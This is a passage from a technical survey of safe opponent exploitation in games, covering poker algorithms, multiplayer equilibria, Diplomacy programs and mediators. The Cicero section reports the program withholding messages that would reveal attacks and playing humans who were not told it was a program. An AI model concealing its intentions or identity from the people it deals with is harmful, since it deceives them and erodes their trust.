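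In the main experiment, CS-RNR confirmed a weakness in only 2 of the 12 subtle opponents, although a perfect response would have gained between 0.20 and 1.84 chips a hand from each. Nearly all of its profit must therefore have come from the opponents with clear blunders. The method with a constant p, which used the same detector, gained an average of 0.370 from the blunderers and 0.017 from the subtle opponents.

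With a detector better suited to longer matches, CS-RNR confirmed 1 of the 12 subtle opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. By then the all-or-nothing rule had a higher average gain against these opponents, because it had found one unrestricted response that won 0.65 chips a hand where CS-RNR's budget limited it to 0.20. If the opponent model is right, a strict budget reduces profit to provide protection that isn't needed.

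Large blunders can also go undetected if they occur in rare situations. Li and Huang created three opponents for a version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three. These opponents played badly only when they held a pair and faced a bet. A perfect response would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand from each, but CS-RNR gained nothing in 800 hands because the situation came up too rarely to confirm the mistake.

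### Games small enough to check

The loss check requires a complete search for the most damaging reply. In Leduc, this search takes 3 milliseconds, while computing the strategy takes almost 7 seconds. In limit hold'em, the fastest exact method in 2011 needed about a day on 72 processors. CS-RNR can revise its strategy at six points in an 800-hand match, so checking the loss each time would have taken about six days. In no-limit hold'em, a complete search is impossible.

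Current approximate searches are not an adequate substitute. Local best response, for example, may miss the most damaging reply, so it could approve a strategy that exceeds the budget. A safe check for large games would have to never underestimate the possible loss. Li and Huang leave developing such a check to future work, and their guarantee currently applies only to games that a computer can search in full.

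## Risking only what the opponent has given away

Under a fixed loss budget, the possible losses add up from round to round. CS-RNR's budget of 0.15 chips a hand, for example, allows an expected loss of 120 chips over an 800-hand match. Another approach is to start with a budget of zero and increase it by the amount the opponent gives away through mistakes.

According to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no program could exploit an opponent without risking the game value. Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2012; journal version 2015). Their algorithms risk only what the opponent has already given away. Over a whole match, the player's expected total is therefore at least the game value times the number of rounds, the same minimum that equilibrium play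 guarantees.

### Gifts

A gift is an opponent's strategy that is not a best response to at least one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player earns more than the game value against a gift just by playing that equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm prove that a player can safely deviate from equilibrium only in games where gifts exist.

To see why, suppose there are no gifts. An equilibrium player then averages the game value against every opponent, so never gets ahead. The first time the player deviates, the opponent might make the most damaging reply and then play an equilibrium strategy for the rest of the match, leaving the player no way to recover the loss.

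Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because uniform play earns 0 against every move. If the opponent alone is given a fourth move that loses 1 to everything, uniform play is still the player's only equilibrium strategy, and the fourth move is a gift. Once the opponent has used it, the player is 1 ahead and can risk playing paper with certainty for one round, because that strategy has an exploitability of 1.

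The table follows a player who expects the opponent to favour rock and keeps a running balance of what it can afford to lose.

| Round | Player's strategy | Opponent's move | Player's average result | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform | Fourth move | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Always paper | Rock | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
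| 5 | Uniform | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

Playing rock doesn't lower the opponent's expected payoff against uniform play, but it was a bad reply to paper in round 2, so it also added to the balance. By round 5 the opponent had won back everything it had given away, and the player returned to uniform play.

This accounting also protects against opponents who pretend to be weak. An opponent who folds for an hour to look weak can, on average, win back no more than they lost by folding.

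### Why luck must not count

The balance must exclude winnings that come from luck. Suppose a player of plain rock-paper-scissors plays uniformly at random in the first round and, after a win, risks the winnings by playing paper in the second. An opponent who knows this rule replies with scissors and wins 1. If the player does not win the first round, they play uniformly again and average 0. The first round also averages 0, and the player wins it a third of the time, so they lose an average of 1/3 over the two rounds. They lose because they risked the lucky wins that were needed to offset the unlucky losses.

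Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms instead add the average result of the player's strategy against the opponent's observed play, minus the game value. In rock-paper-scissors this means averaging over the player's own random choice. In poker the algorithm must also average over the cards, and one hand reveals only a little of the opponent's strategy. The algorithm therefore assumes that the opponent did what it was seen to do with the card it held, and would have made the most damaging choice in every other situation. If τ is that imagined opponent and s is the player's strategy, the new balance is

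k + u(s, τ) − v

Suppose the second player in Kuhn's three-card game plays the equilibrium strategy and bets with a 3. The opponent, who passed at first, calls with a 1 and loses 2 units. An opponent who always did this but otherwise played perfectly would lose an extra 1/6 of a unit per hand, so the balance rises by 1/6, not by 2. A call with a 2 would have left the balance unchanged, because against equilibrium play it does no worse on average than folding.

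This is very cautious. Even if the opponent always calls with a 1, the player sees it happen in only one hand in six, so the balance grows by an average of 1/36 per hand.

The calculation also requires seeing the opponent's card after every hand, which ordinary poker does not allow. An opponent who folds a 3 to a bluff has made a serious mistake, but folding a 2 costs nothing. A player who cannot see which card was folded therefore cannot safely count the fold as a gift.

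### Three ways to spend the balance

Ganzfried and Sandholm's main algorithms differ in when they use the balance:

- **Risk what you've won in expectation (RWYWE)** plays the strategy that earns most against the opponent model among those whose exploitability is no higher than the current balance.
- **Best equilibrium and full exploitation when possible (BEFEWP)** waits until the balance covers the exploitability of an unrestricted best response, and then plays that response. Until then, it plays whichever equilibrium strategy earns most against the model.
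- **Best equilibrium followed by full exploitation (BEFFE)** saves the balance until it can pay for a best response in every remaining round.

Suppose the fourth move in the example lost only 1/3, and the opponent has just used it for the first time. Against the rock-heavy opponent, RWYWE would immediately play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which has an exploitability of 1/3. BEFEWP would keep playing uniformly until the opponent had used the fourth move three times. With the same three gifts, BEFFE would keep playing uniformly until the last round.

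The proof of safety, which Jeary and Turrini set out for their own versions of the algorithms, has three steps:

1. The balance never falls below zero. It starts at zero, and the player never uses a strategy that could lose more than the current balance.
2. On average, the balance never exceeds what the player has really gained over the game value, because the algorithm assumes the worst about everything it did not see.
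3. The player's expected total over T rounds is therefore at least T × v plus the expected final balance, which can't be negative.

As with CS-RNR, the guarantee does not depend on the opponent model, so a bad model can only waste the balance.

### Results in enlarged versions of Kuhn's game

Jeary and Turrini tested modified versions of the three algorithms against the four types of opponent that Ganzfried and Sandholm had used. One test game was Kuhn's poker with six cards instead of three. The program always played first, a disadvantage of about 0.061 units a hand. The table gives average winnings per hand over 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands each, starting from a near-exact equilibrium. The random opponent chooses among its actions with equal probability. The near-equilibrium opponent keeps each probability within 0.2 of an equilibrium strategy. The switching opponent plays at random for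 the first 100 hands and a best response for the other 900.

| Player | Random | Near-equilibrium | Switching | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy throughout | 0.141 | −0.0376 | −0.0412 | −0.0611 |
| BEFFE version | 0.172 | −0.0370 | −0.0420 | −0.0611 |
| BEFEWP version | 0.202 | −0.0366 | −0.0397 | −0.0611 |
| RWYWE version | 0.270 | −0.0360 | −0.0352 | −0.0609 |

The RWYWE version did best, winning almost twice as much as equilibrium play against the random opponent. It also came out ahead against the switching opponent, even though that opponent attacked it for nine tenths of the match. The BEFFE version did slightly worse than equilibrium play against the switching opponent, probably because it saved its balance for the end, when the opponent was no longer making mistakes.

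Against the near-equilibrium opponent, the best algorithm gained only 0.0016 units a hand, or 1.6 units a match, although this opponent was giving away about 24 units a match, judging by what the equilibrium strategy won from it. The cautious accounting is a likely reason, since with six cards the player seldom sees any particular mistake. In a second game, with three cards but four bet sizes, the RWYWE version gained 0.017 units a hand against the same type of opponent. Both games are tiny, and a player who chooses at random gives away far more than most real opponents do.

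### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on. In large games, programs have only approximate ones, and an opponent can hold their average result below the game value even when the balance is zero. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game value v with v′, the worst average result the program's starting strategy can get. They call an algorithm prime-safe if its expected total over T rounds is at least T × v′. The same proof works with v′ in place of v.

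This lower standard lets the program risk more. If the starting strategy has an exploitability of β, then v′ = v − β, so the balance grows by an extra β every round. For example, the earlier rock-paper-scissors blueprint plays paper half the time and has a worst-case average of −0.25. A player who starts with it averages 0 against a uniform opponent, and so adds 0.25 to the balance every round, even though that opponent has made no exploitable mistake.

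After 100 such rounds, the player can risk losing 25 points more than its starting strategy would. It might then lose those points by following a wrong model after the opponent has changed strategy. Prime-safety guarantees only that the player will do no worse than its starting strategy would have done against the most damaging opponent, so the player may still do worse than that strategy would have done against the opponent it actually faced.

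In the experiments, however, the extra freedom mostly helped. Jeary and Turrini solved smaller games with three, four or five cards and crudely converted the strategies to the six-card game. The table compares each starting strategy with the RWYWE version built on it, in units per hand.

| Cards in the solved game | Guaranteed average (v′) | Random opponent: unchanged / exploiting | Switching opponent: unchanged / exploiting |
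|---|---|---|---|
| Six | −0.061 | 0.141 / 0.270 | −0.041 / −0.035 |
| Five | −0.072 | 0.050 / 0.371 | −0.060 / −0.035 |
| Four | −0.075 | 0.079 / 0.400 | −0.060 / −0.034 |
| Three | −0.098 | 0.036 / 0.481 | −0.085 / −0.047 |

The weakest starting strategy led to the highest winnings against the random opponent because it allowed the most risk. A designer with a better strategy could take as much risk by accepting a lower minimum. Against the switching opponent, exploitation improved on every starting strategy, but the three-card version still did worse than the others.

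Jeary and Turrini suggest that their algorithms could scale to no-limit hold'em. But the algorithms have to calculate v′ and then, after every hand, find the most damaging opponent consistent with what happened. Both calculations search the whole game, which is also what confines CS-RNR to small games.

### A limit for the match or for each round

Under a fixed budget, each strategy must satisfy the limit regardless of what happened earlier. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies such a limit even to strategies that a program plays only to learn about its opponent. Ge and colleagues' adaptation safety similarly requires that no strategy be more exploitable than the blueprint. Jeary and Turrini's algorithms, by contrast, allow a single round to be much riskier than the starting strategy if the opponent has given away enough in earlier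 rounds to offset the risk.

The difference matters most against opponents whose only mistake is playing actions with the wrong frequencies. In plain rock-paper-scissors, the rock-heavy opponent never gives a gift, so Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms play uniformly forever and win nothing. With a fixed budget of 0.1, a player can win 0.05 a round from the same opponent, or 50 points over 1,000 rounds, but could lose 100 points if the model of the opponent is wrong. Against opponents who blunder often, Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms can do better, because they can build up a large enough balance of gifts to risk a full best response, which a small fixed budget never allows.

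McCracken and Bowling's safe policy selection, an older algorithm for games like rock-paper-scissors, falls between the two. It keeps a similar balance but adds a small allowance in every round, such as β/t in round t. Because the allowances shrink, the average loss per round approaches zero in an endless match. But after 1,000 rounds the allowances add up to about 7.5β, so a player in a finite match can still end below the game value. Jeary and Turrini regard this as the method's main theoretical drawback.

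None of these guarantees covers how much the player will win. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on both losses and winnings. In a game with a value of zero, their algorithm loses at most 1 unit in expectation over the whole match (1 unit is the difference between the best and worst results of a round). Against a fixed opponent with an exploitable weakness, its winnings grow in proportion to the length of the match. The algorithm needs no opponent model and uses only its own results, but the equilibrium strategy must play every action with some minimum probability.

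Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, so accepting a tiny expected loss makes exploitation possible even in a game without gifts. The algorithm mixes equilibrium play with a learning algorithm, which starts with very little weight. It doubles that weight whenever the results suggest that equilibrium play is missing enough profit.

The algorithm can take a long time to profit. By the formula in Müller and colleagues' proof, it would start a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors with a weight of 0.7% on learning. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it would need about 560 rounds to raise this weight to 1.4%.

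## What remains of the guarantee with several players or shared interests

The safety guarantees described so far depend on the game value, which exists only in two-player zero-sum games. Every finite game has an equilibrium, including games with more players or partly shared interests. But in those games, an equilibrium strategy can work badly with the strategies others have chosen, and other players can harm someone who follows it without making any mistake themselves. Researchers therefore disagree about whether equilibrium play is still a safe default in these games.

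### Equilibria that do not fit together

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the clash with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly.

Suppose three players choose hours on a clock face, and each scores the distance in hours to the nearest rival. The positions 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium in which everyone scores 4. So do 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If each player has a different arrangement in mind, they might pick 12, 1 and 10 and score 1, 1 and 2. Facebook AI pointed out when it announced the poker program Pluribus that a player in such a game can lose even while playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

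Equilibrium selection is the problem of settling on one equilibrium among several. It does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, but with shared interests it arises even between two players. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and the payoffs are the same either way. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the similar example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow local custom instead of a solution it found by playing against itself.

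Equilibria are also harder to find in these games, and CFR is no longer guaranteed to converge to one.

### Harm to a player who has made no mistake

Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If everyone chooses at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages 0. If two of them start showing heads every time, the third, still following the same equilibrium strategy, shows tails half the time and pays 2 each time, for an average loss of 1 a round. Always showing heads would stop the losses, but this requires predicting the other two. If those two secretly agreed before each round to show the same randomly chosen side, the third player would lose an average of 1 a round with any strategy.

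Even one player's change of strategy can have this effect. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example with three players, here called A, B and C. A has an old move and a new one, B can stay or leave, and C has no choices.

| A's move | B's move | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | Stay | 0 | −1 | 1 |
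| New | Leave | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At first A plays the old move and B stays. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. A then switches to the new move, which leaves A's payoff unchanged but moves 1 from B to C. In a two-player zero-sum game, a change that leaves A's payoff unchanged cannot hurt B. B would have been safe by leaving, but staying was just as good while A played the old move, so B had no reason at the equilibrium to prefer leaving.

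### Checking each update

Poker programs that refine a blueprint strategy during play routinely make changes like A's. With two players, safe subgame solving only needs to check that the opponent cannot earn more than before. In the three-player example, the same check on B would pass, because B can still earn 0 by leaving. Only C's extra unit shows that the update has moved value from one opponent to another.

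Li and Huang therefore look at all the opponents together. They measure a set of strategies by its best-response gap, the most that any one player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The gap is zero in an equilibrium and rises from 0 to 1 in the example, because B could now gain 1 by leaving. They prove that when one player updates their strategy in a subgame, the gap rises by at most the sum of four amounts:

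- the profit that the blueprint left for the updating player to collect in the subgame
- the part of that profit that the new strategy still misses
- the total that the opponents could now earn in the subgame beyond what the blueprint promised them
- the most by which the players' combined payoff could change, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee

After each update, the program calculates a tighter version of this bound. It keeps the blueprint if the result is above a chosen tolerance.

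Li and Huang tested the check on versions of Kuhn's game and Leduc hold'em for more than two players. They called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes (an ante is a player's compulsory first payment). In the table, "best response" means the updating player switched to the most profitable reply to the others' current strategies, and "standard" means a method adapted from two-player subgame solving.

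| Game | Update | Harmful | Accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, three players | Best response | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc, three players | Standard | 2% | 86% |
| Kuhn, three players | Best response | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn, three players | Standard | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn, six players | Best response | 100% | 0% |
| Kuhn, six players | Standard | 36% | 64% |

Unchecked best-response updates were harmful in 12% to 100% of cases. The standard method was much safer but still caused harm in most of the games. The check rejected every harmful update. In three-player Kuhn it also rejected about 30 harmless standard updates in every 100. With six players it accepted all the harmless ones and took about 27 seconds, compared with almost three hours for the standard update itself.

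The proof covers one player updating at a time and requires a search to the end of the game, so it does not yet apply to programs that search only part of the way ahead. A small gap doesn't limit a player's losses either. In the heads-or-tails game, random play has a gap of zero, yet each player can lose an average of 1 a round if the other two change their strategies. Li and Huang's check can therefore keep a program from moving much further from equilibrium than its blueprint, but it does not restore the minimum payoff that equilibrium play guarantees with two players.

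### Pluribus

In 2019, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm argued that no game-theoretic concept convincingly defined optimal play with so many players, so they aimed instead to build a program that consistently beat people.

Pluribus computed its blueprint with a form of CFR in eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. During a hand, it searched a few moves ahead for a better strategy. Where the search stopped, it allowed each player four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This made Pluribus less likely to choose an unbalanced strategy that would work against only one kind of continuation.

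Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of thirteen who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not deliberately collude, because Pluribus receives no information about who its opponents are and never adapts to them.

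Pluribus played very well with neither a guarantee nor a model of its opponents, which is a fair point in favour of equilibrium methods. Brown and Sandholm add that opponent modelling needed too many hands to be competitive against people in large games. But the size of Pluribus's advantage is uncertain because the margins of error were wide, and nobody trained an adversary to search for its weaknesses, as researchers later did with KataGo. Poker also gives players little reason to cooperate.

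### Self-play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a better test of cooperation. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Everyone reveals their orders simultaneously. A unit often needs support from a neighbouring unit to take a territory, and the supporting unit can belong to another player. Only one player can win outright, but winning without allies is very hard. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

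Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA uses a neural network to propose a small selection for each player. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among these with regret matching and trains its networks on the result.

DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Against top human players, it took 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but exploitable, and an adversary trained against it won about 90% of games.

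In seven-player Diplomacy, players share one point if nobody wins outright, so players of equal strength average 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one program among six copies of another. The programs included DipNet, which imitates human play, and SearchBot, which adds a search for an equilibrium to a model trained on human games.

| Single player | Six others | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
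| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |

DORA scored above average among the weak DipNets, but less than half as well as SearchBot did. It scored below average among SearchBots. Yet a single SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs, so weak play by DORA cannot explain both results. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had learned an equilibrium very different from the one people play. Separate training runs apparently led to different equilibria too, since a single DORA did badly among copies from another run.

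The support rule shows how this can happen. Suppose two allies want to take a territory, which requires one to attack and the other to support. It may not matter who does which, so both arrangements are equilibria. If each expects the other to attack, both order support and nothing happens. Their plans also fail if they have different territories in mind. More computation does not solve this problem, because a program that has only played itself has no evidence about which arrangement its allies expect.

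### Planning that stays close to human play

An obvious remedy is to imitate people, but imitators tend to be weaker than the players they copy. Jacob and colleagues combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high payoff but also tends to play as people usually do. Each player therefore chooses the strategy π that maximises

expected payoff − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

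Here τ is the anchor, a neural network's estimate of how people play in the current position. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ, and it is zero when the two are the same. The number λ sets how strongly the player sticks to human habits. The best strategy under this formula gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average payoff of action a against the strategies predicted for the other players.

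Suppose people in a certain position support their neighbour 80% of the time and attack alone 20% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.1 points more. With λ = 0.1, the weight for attacking is 0.2 × e, or 0.54, compared with 0.8 for supporting, so piKL predicts an attack 40% of the time.

| λ | Predicted chance of attacking alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.03 | 88% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

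The predictions therefore reproduce human habits when λ is large and have players choose the action with the highest payoff when λ is small. An action that people never take has zero probability at any λ.

The payoffs depend on what everyone else does, so piKL does these calculations for all the players, updates the payoffs and repeats. In effect, it looks for an equilibrium of a modified game that penalises unusual play. The anchor helps with equilibrium selection because it favours arrangements that people already use. In two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues prove that the result is also close to an ordinary equilibrium if λ is small.

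In tests on no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation model. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no anchor and predicted orders more accurately, so staying slightly closer to human play improved results even when the goal was to win. DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of people's orders.

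### Diplodocus against people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL during self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. The program draws λ at random from a range for each player, so that its predictions cover both players who follow human habits closely and more calculating ones. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, which lets it depart from human habits when another move is clearly better.

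Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The tournament also included the programs DORA and BRBot. BRBot learned an approximate best response to a model that imitates people, so it is close to a pure exploiter. The table shows how the programs ranked among the 43 players with at least five games, using a rating that accounts for their opponents' strength.

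| Program | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

DORA scored about half as much as either version of Diplodocus and slightly less than the 14.3% average. This is the clearest evidence that equilibrium play learned through self-play is not a safe default when success depends on allies.

The tournament gives much less evidence about whether exploitation is worse than Diplodocus's approach. Each program played only 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim a clear difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, or between Diplodocus and the best people. In a larger set of games among programs, however, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, while BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot relied too much on flaws in its model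 of people, including blunders that real players seldom make. The poker counter-strategies of 2007 were brittle for a similar reason.

Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, but nothing makes them keep their promises. Cicero, the program that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combines a language model with piKL. It chooses its moves and messages in four steps:

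1. It predicts what each of the other players will do. The anchor now depends on the conversation as well as the board, so a promise of support makes support more likely in the prediction.
2. It chooses the action that earns most against these predictions, with a small penalty for actions that people would be unlikely to take after the same conversation.
3. It writes messages that fit a plan for both sides, made up of its own intended action and an action for the recipient. For the recipient, it picks whichever of their likely or beneficial actions is best for Cicero.
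4. It discards messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would reduce its expected payoff, for example by revealing an attack.

In one game, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. Bakhtin and colleagues compared its plans after three possible replies. When England agreed to withdraw, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that it would, and pulled back its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack about 90% of the time and kept its defences in place. When England demanded that Cicero leave two territories, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they were, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable. Cicero's predictions take account of whether the other player would profit from breaking a promise, but it does not try to detect lies directly.

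Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who were not told it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Its messages reflected its plans at the time, but it revised those plans after every message it sent or received, so an honest statement could be false by the end of the turn.

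A later assessment, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), confirmed that Cicero could win most games but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists skills that mastery would require, including keeping words and actions consistent, discussing long-term alliances as well as immediate tactics, and using messages to persuade or deceive. Cicero's success may therefore have come more from choosing good moves than from persuading people. This is plausible because Cicero considered how a message would affect the current turn but not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The games were also fast, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so players had little time to notice odd messages. They did not show how people would treat an ally they knew was a machine.

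### Predicting people without exploiting them

The Diplomacy results support a third position, alongside equilibrium play and exploitation. When cooperation matters, a program has to predict how people actually behave, because it can't follow their conventions without knowing them. But it can use those predictions to coordinate with people rather than exploit them. A driver who predicts that oncoming traffic will keep left, and so keeps left too, makes everyone safer. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, anything a player gains from a prediction comes at the opponent's expense.

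Supporters of equilibrium play can reply that piKL still computes an equilibrium, although of a modified game, and that Pluribus needed no human data. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may have been enough for Pluribus because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. If so, the choice of method depends mainly on how much a game rewards cooperation and less on the number of players.

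Those who favour exploitation can object that Diplodocus and Cicero also respond to predictions in whatever way gives them the highest payoff. Cicero can use the same forecast to rely on a truce or to spot a border that an ally has left undefended, and nothing in piKL rules out an attack. Whether a program uses its predictions to help or exploit people depends on the payoffs its designers give it and on what the game rewards. Diplomacy rewards both cooperation and well-timed betrayal, so good results there do not show that a program treats cooperation as a goal in itself.

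Predictions of allies can be wrong, just like predictions of opponents. The piKL anchor comes from past human games, and people may change their habits once they know how a program behaves. The two tournaments did not measure how much Diplodocus or Cicero would lose to people who had learned their strategies.

### Limiting the risk when interests overlap

Safe exploitation takes a different form in two-player games with partly shared interests. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) distinguishes two goals an opponent may have when a player's prediction about it is wrong. The opponent may be trying to earn as much as possible or to do the player as much damage as possible. In a zero-sum game these goals are the same. When interests overlap, a selfish opponent may be far less dangerous than a hostile one, and a player who prepares only for the hostile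 one misses opportunities to cooperate.

Their method, the restricted Stackelberg response with safety, treats the two risks separately. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and makes the reply that is best for the follower. The method chooses the strategy that earns the player most on average if the opponent

- follows the prediction with probability w
- otherwise replies selfishly, as a Stackelberg follower would.

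The method considers only strategies whose worst-case average payoff is at most r below the safety value, which is the most a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The designer can therefore choose how much to trust the prediction separately from how much risk to accept.

Damer and Gini demonstrate the method with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, in which some pairs of moves give both players an extra 0.5 and others take 0.5 from both. The program predicts that the opponent will play rock. The best reply to rock is Spock, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right but loses 0.5 to a selfish opponent who knows it is coming. Playing Spock 60% of the time and scissors 40% earns 0.7 in both cases, because rock is then one of the selfish opponent's best replies.

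| Strategy | Opponent plays rock as predicted | Opponent replies selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| Spock 60%, scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Always playing Spock therefore gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 if it is wrong. It is worth the risk only if 0.8w is more than 1.2(1 − w), that is, if w is above 0.6. Both strategies require a high risk limit, since a hostile opponent could hold the mixture to −0.6 and constant Spock to −1.5. With r = 0, the program would choose all five moves equally often, whatever the prediction.

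The advantage of committing to a strategy is clearer in the Traveller's Dilemma. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets an extra 1 and the other loses 1. Both naming 1 is an equilibrium, and players who keep undercutting each other end up there, with 1 each. But if one player commits to 10, a selfish opponent's best replies are 9 and 10, which both earn the opponent 10. The committed player then receives at least 8.

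Damer and Gini tested several methods over 100 rounds against an opponent who always knew the player's strategy and replied selfishly. The restricted Nash response, which works well in poker, quickly settled into the equilibrium at 1. It requires the player's strategy to be a best response as well, which rules out committing to a high number. The restricted Stackelberg response did much better. Against a hostile opponent, only the version with a risk limit eventually fell back to naming 1.

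In some games, the opponent has a move that hurts the player whatever the player does. The safety value is then so low that the limit r no longer rules out risky strategies. Damer and Gini's program also learns w and r from earlier rounds, so an opponent who plays predictably for 50 rounds can lead it to rely more on its predictions and then switch. In their tests, the program did not adjust until its predictions reflected the change. Damer and Gini give no performance guarantee for how the program learns w, and they tested the method only on small two-player games.

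## What kind of planning a fair mediator needs

A mediator is a third party that proposes or recommends outcomes to the players. It isn't trying to beat them, but it still has to plan for how they will respond, because a proposal achieves nothing unless they accept it. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, who described steering disputes without the power to impose or enforce an agreement.

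A mediator might try to work out three things about each party:

- what the party wants, including which issues matter most to it
- how the party will respond to a particular proposal
- how far the party would give way under pressure

A mediator can use the same fact in three ways. If a seller needs cash by Friday, the mediator can arrange quick payment, predict that the seller will accept an offer that includes it, or press the seller to lower the price.

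### Recommendations that nobody gains by ignoring

If a mediator knows what the parties want, it can look for a recommendation that each would follow out of self-interest. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two companies choose how their AI negotiating agents will communicate. Company 1 has a powerful language model and prefers free-form language. Company 2 has a weaker model and prefers structured messages. If they choose different formats, the agents misunderstand each other and both companies lose. The table lists company 1's payoff first, then company 2's.

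| | Company 2 chooses language | Company 2 chooses structured |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 chooses language | 5 and 3 | −2 and −2 |
| Company 1 chooses structured | −2 and −2 | 3 and 5 |

Matching on either format is an equilibrium, but the companies cannot know which one to expect. In a third equilibrium, each company independently picks its preferred format with probability 7/12. The formats then match only 49% of the time, and each company's average payoff is 11/12.

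Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends that both companies use language on heads and structured messages on tails. When company 1 hears "language", it knows that company 2 has heard the same, so it earns 5 by following the advice and loses 2 by ignoring it. When it hears "structured", it earns 3 by following the advice and still loses 2 by ignoring it. The same is true for company 2, with the 5 and 3 swapped. Both companies therefore follow the advice, and each earns 4 on average.

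This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator draws a set of recommendations from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only their own. Let P(a, b) be the probability of recommending a to player 1 and b to player 2. Player 1 has no reason to replace a with another action a′ if

Σ_b P(a, b) × [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0

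and the same must hold for every recommendation to either player. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can efficiently find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The mediator needs to know the payoffs, but it does not need a model of how either company usually behaves.

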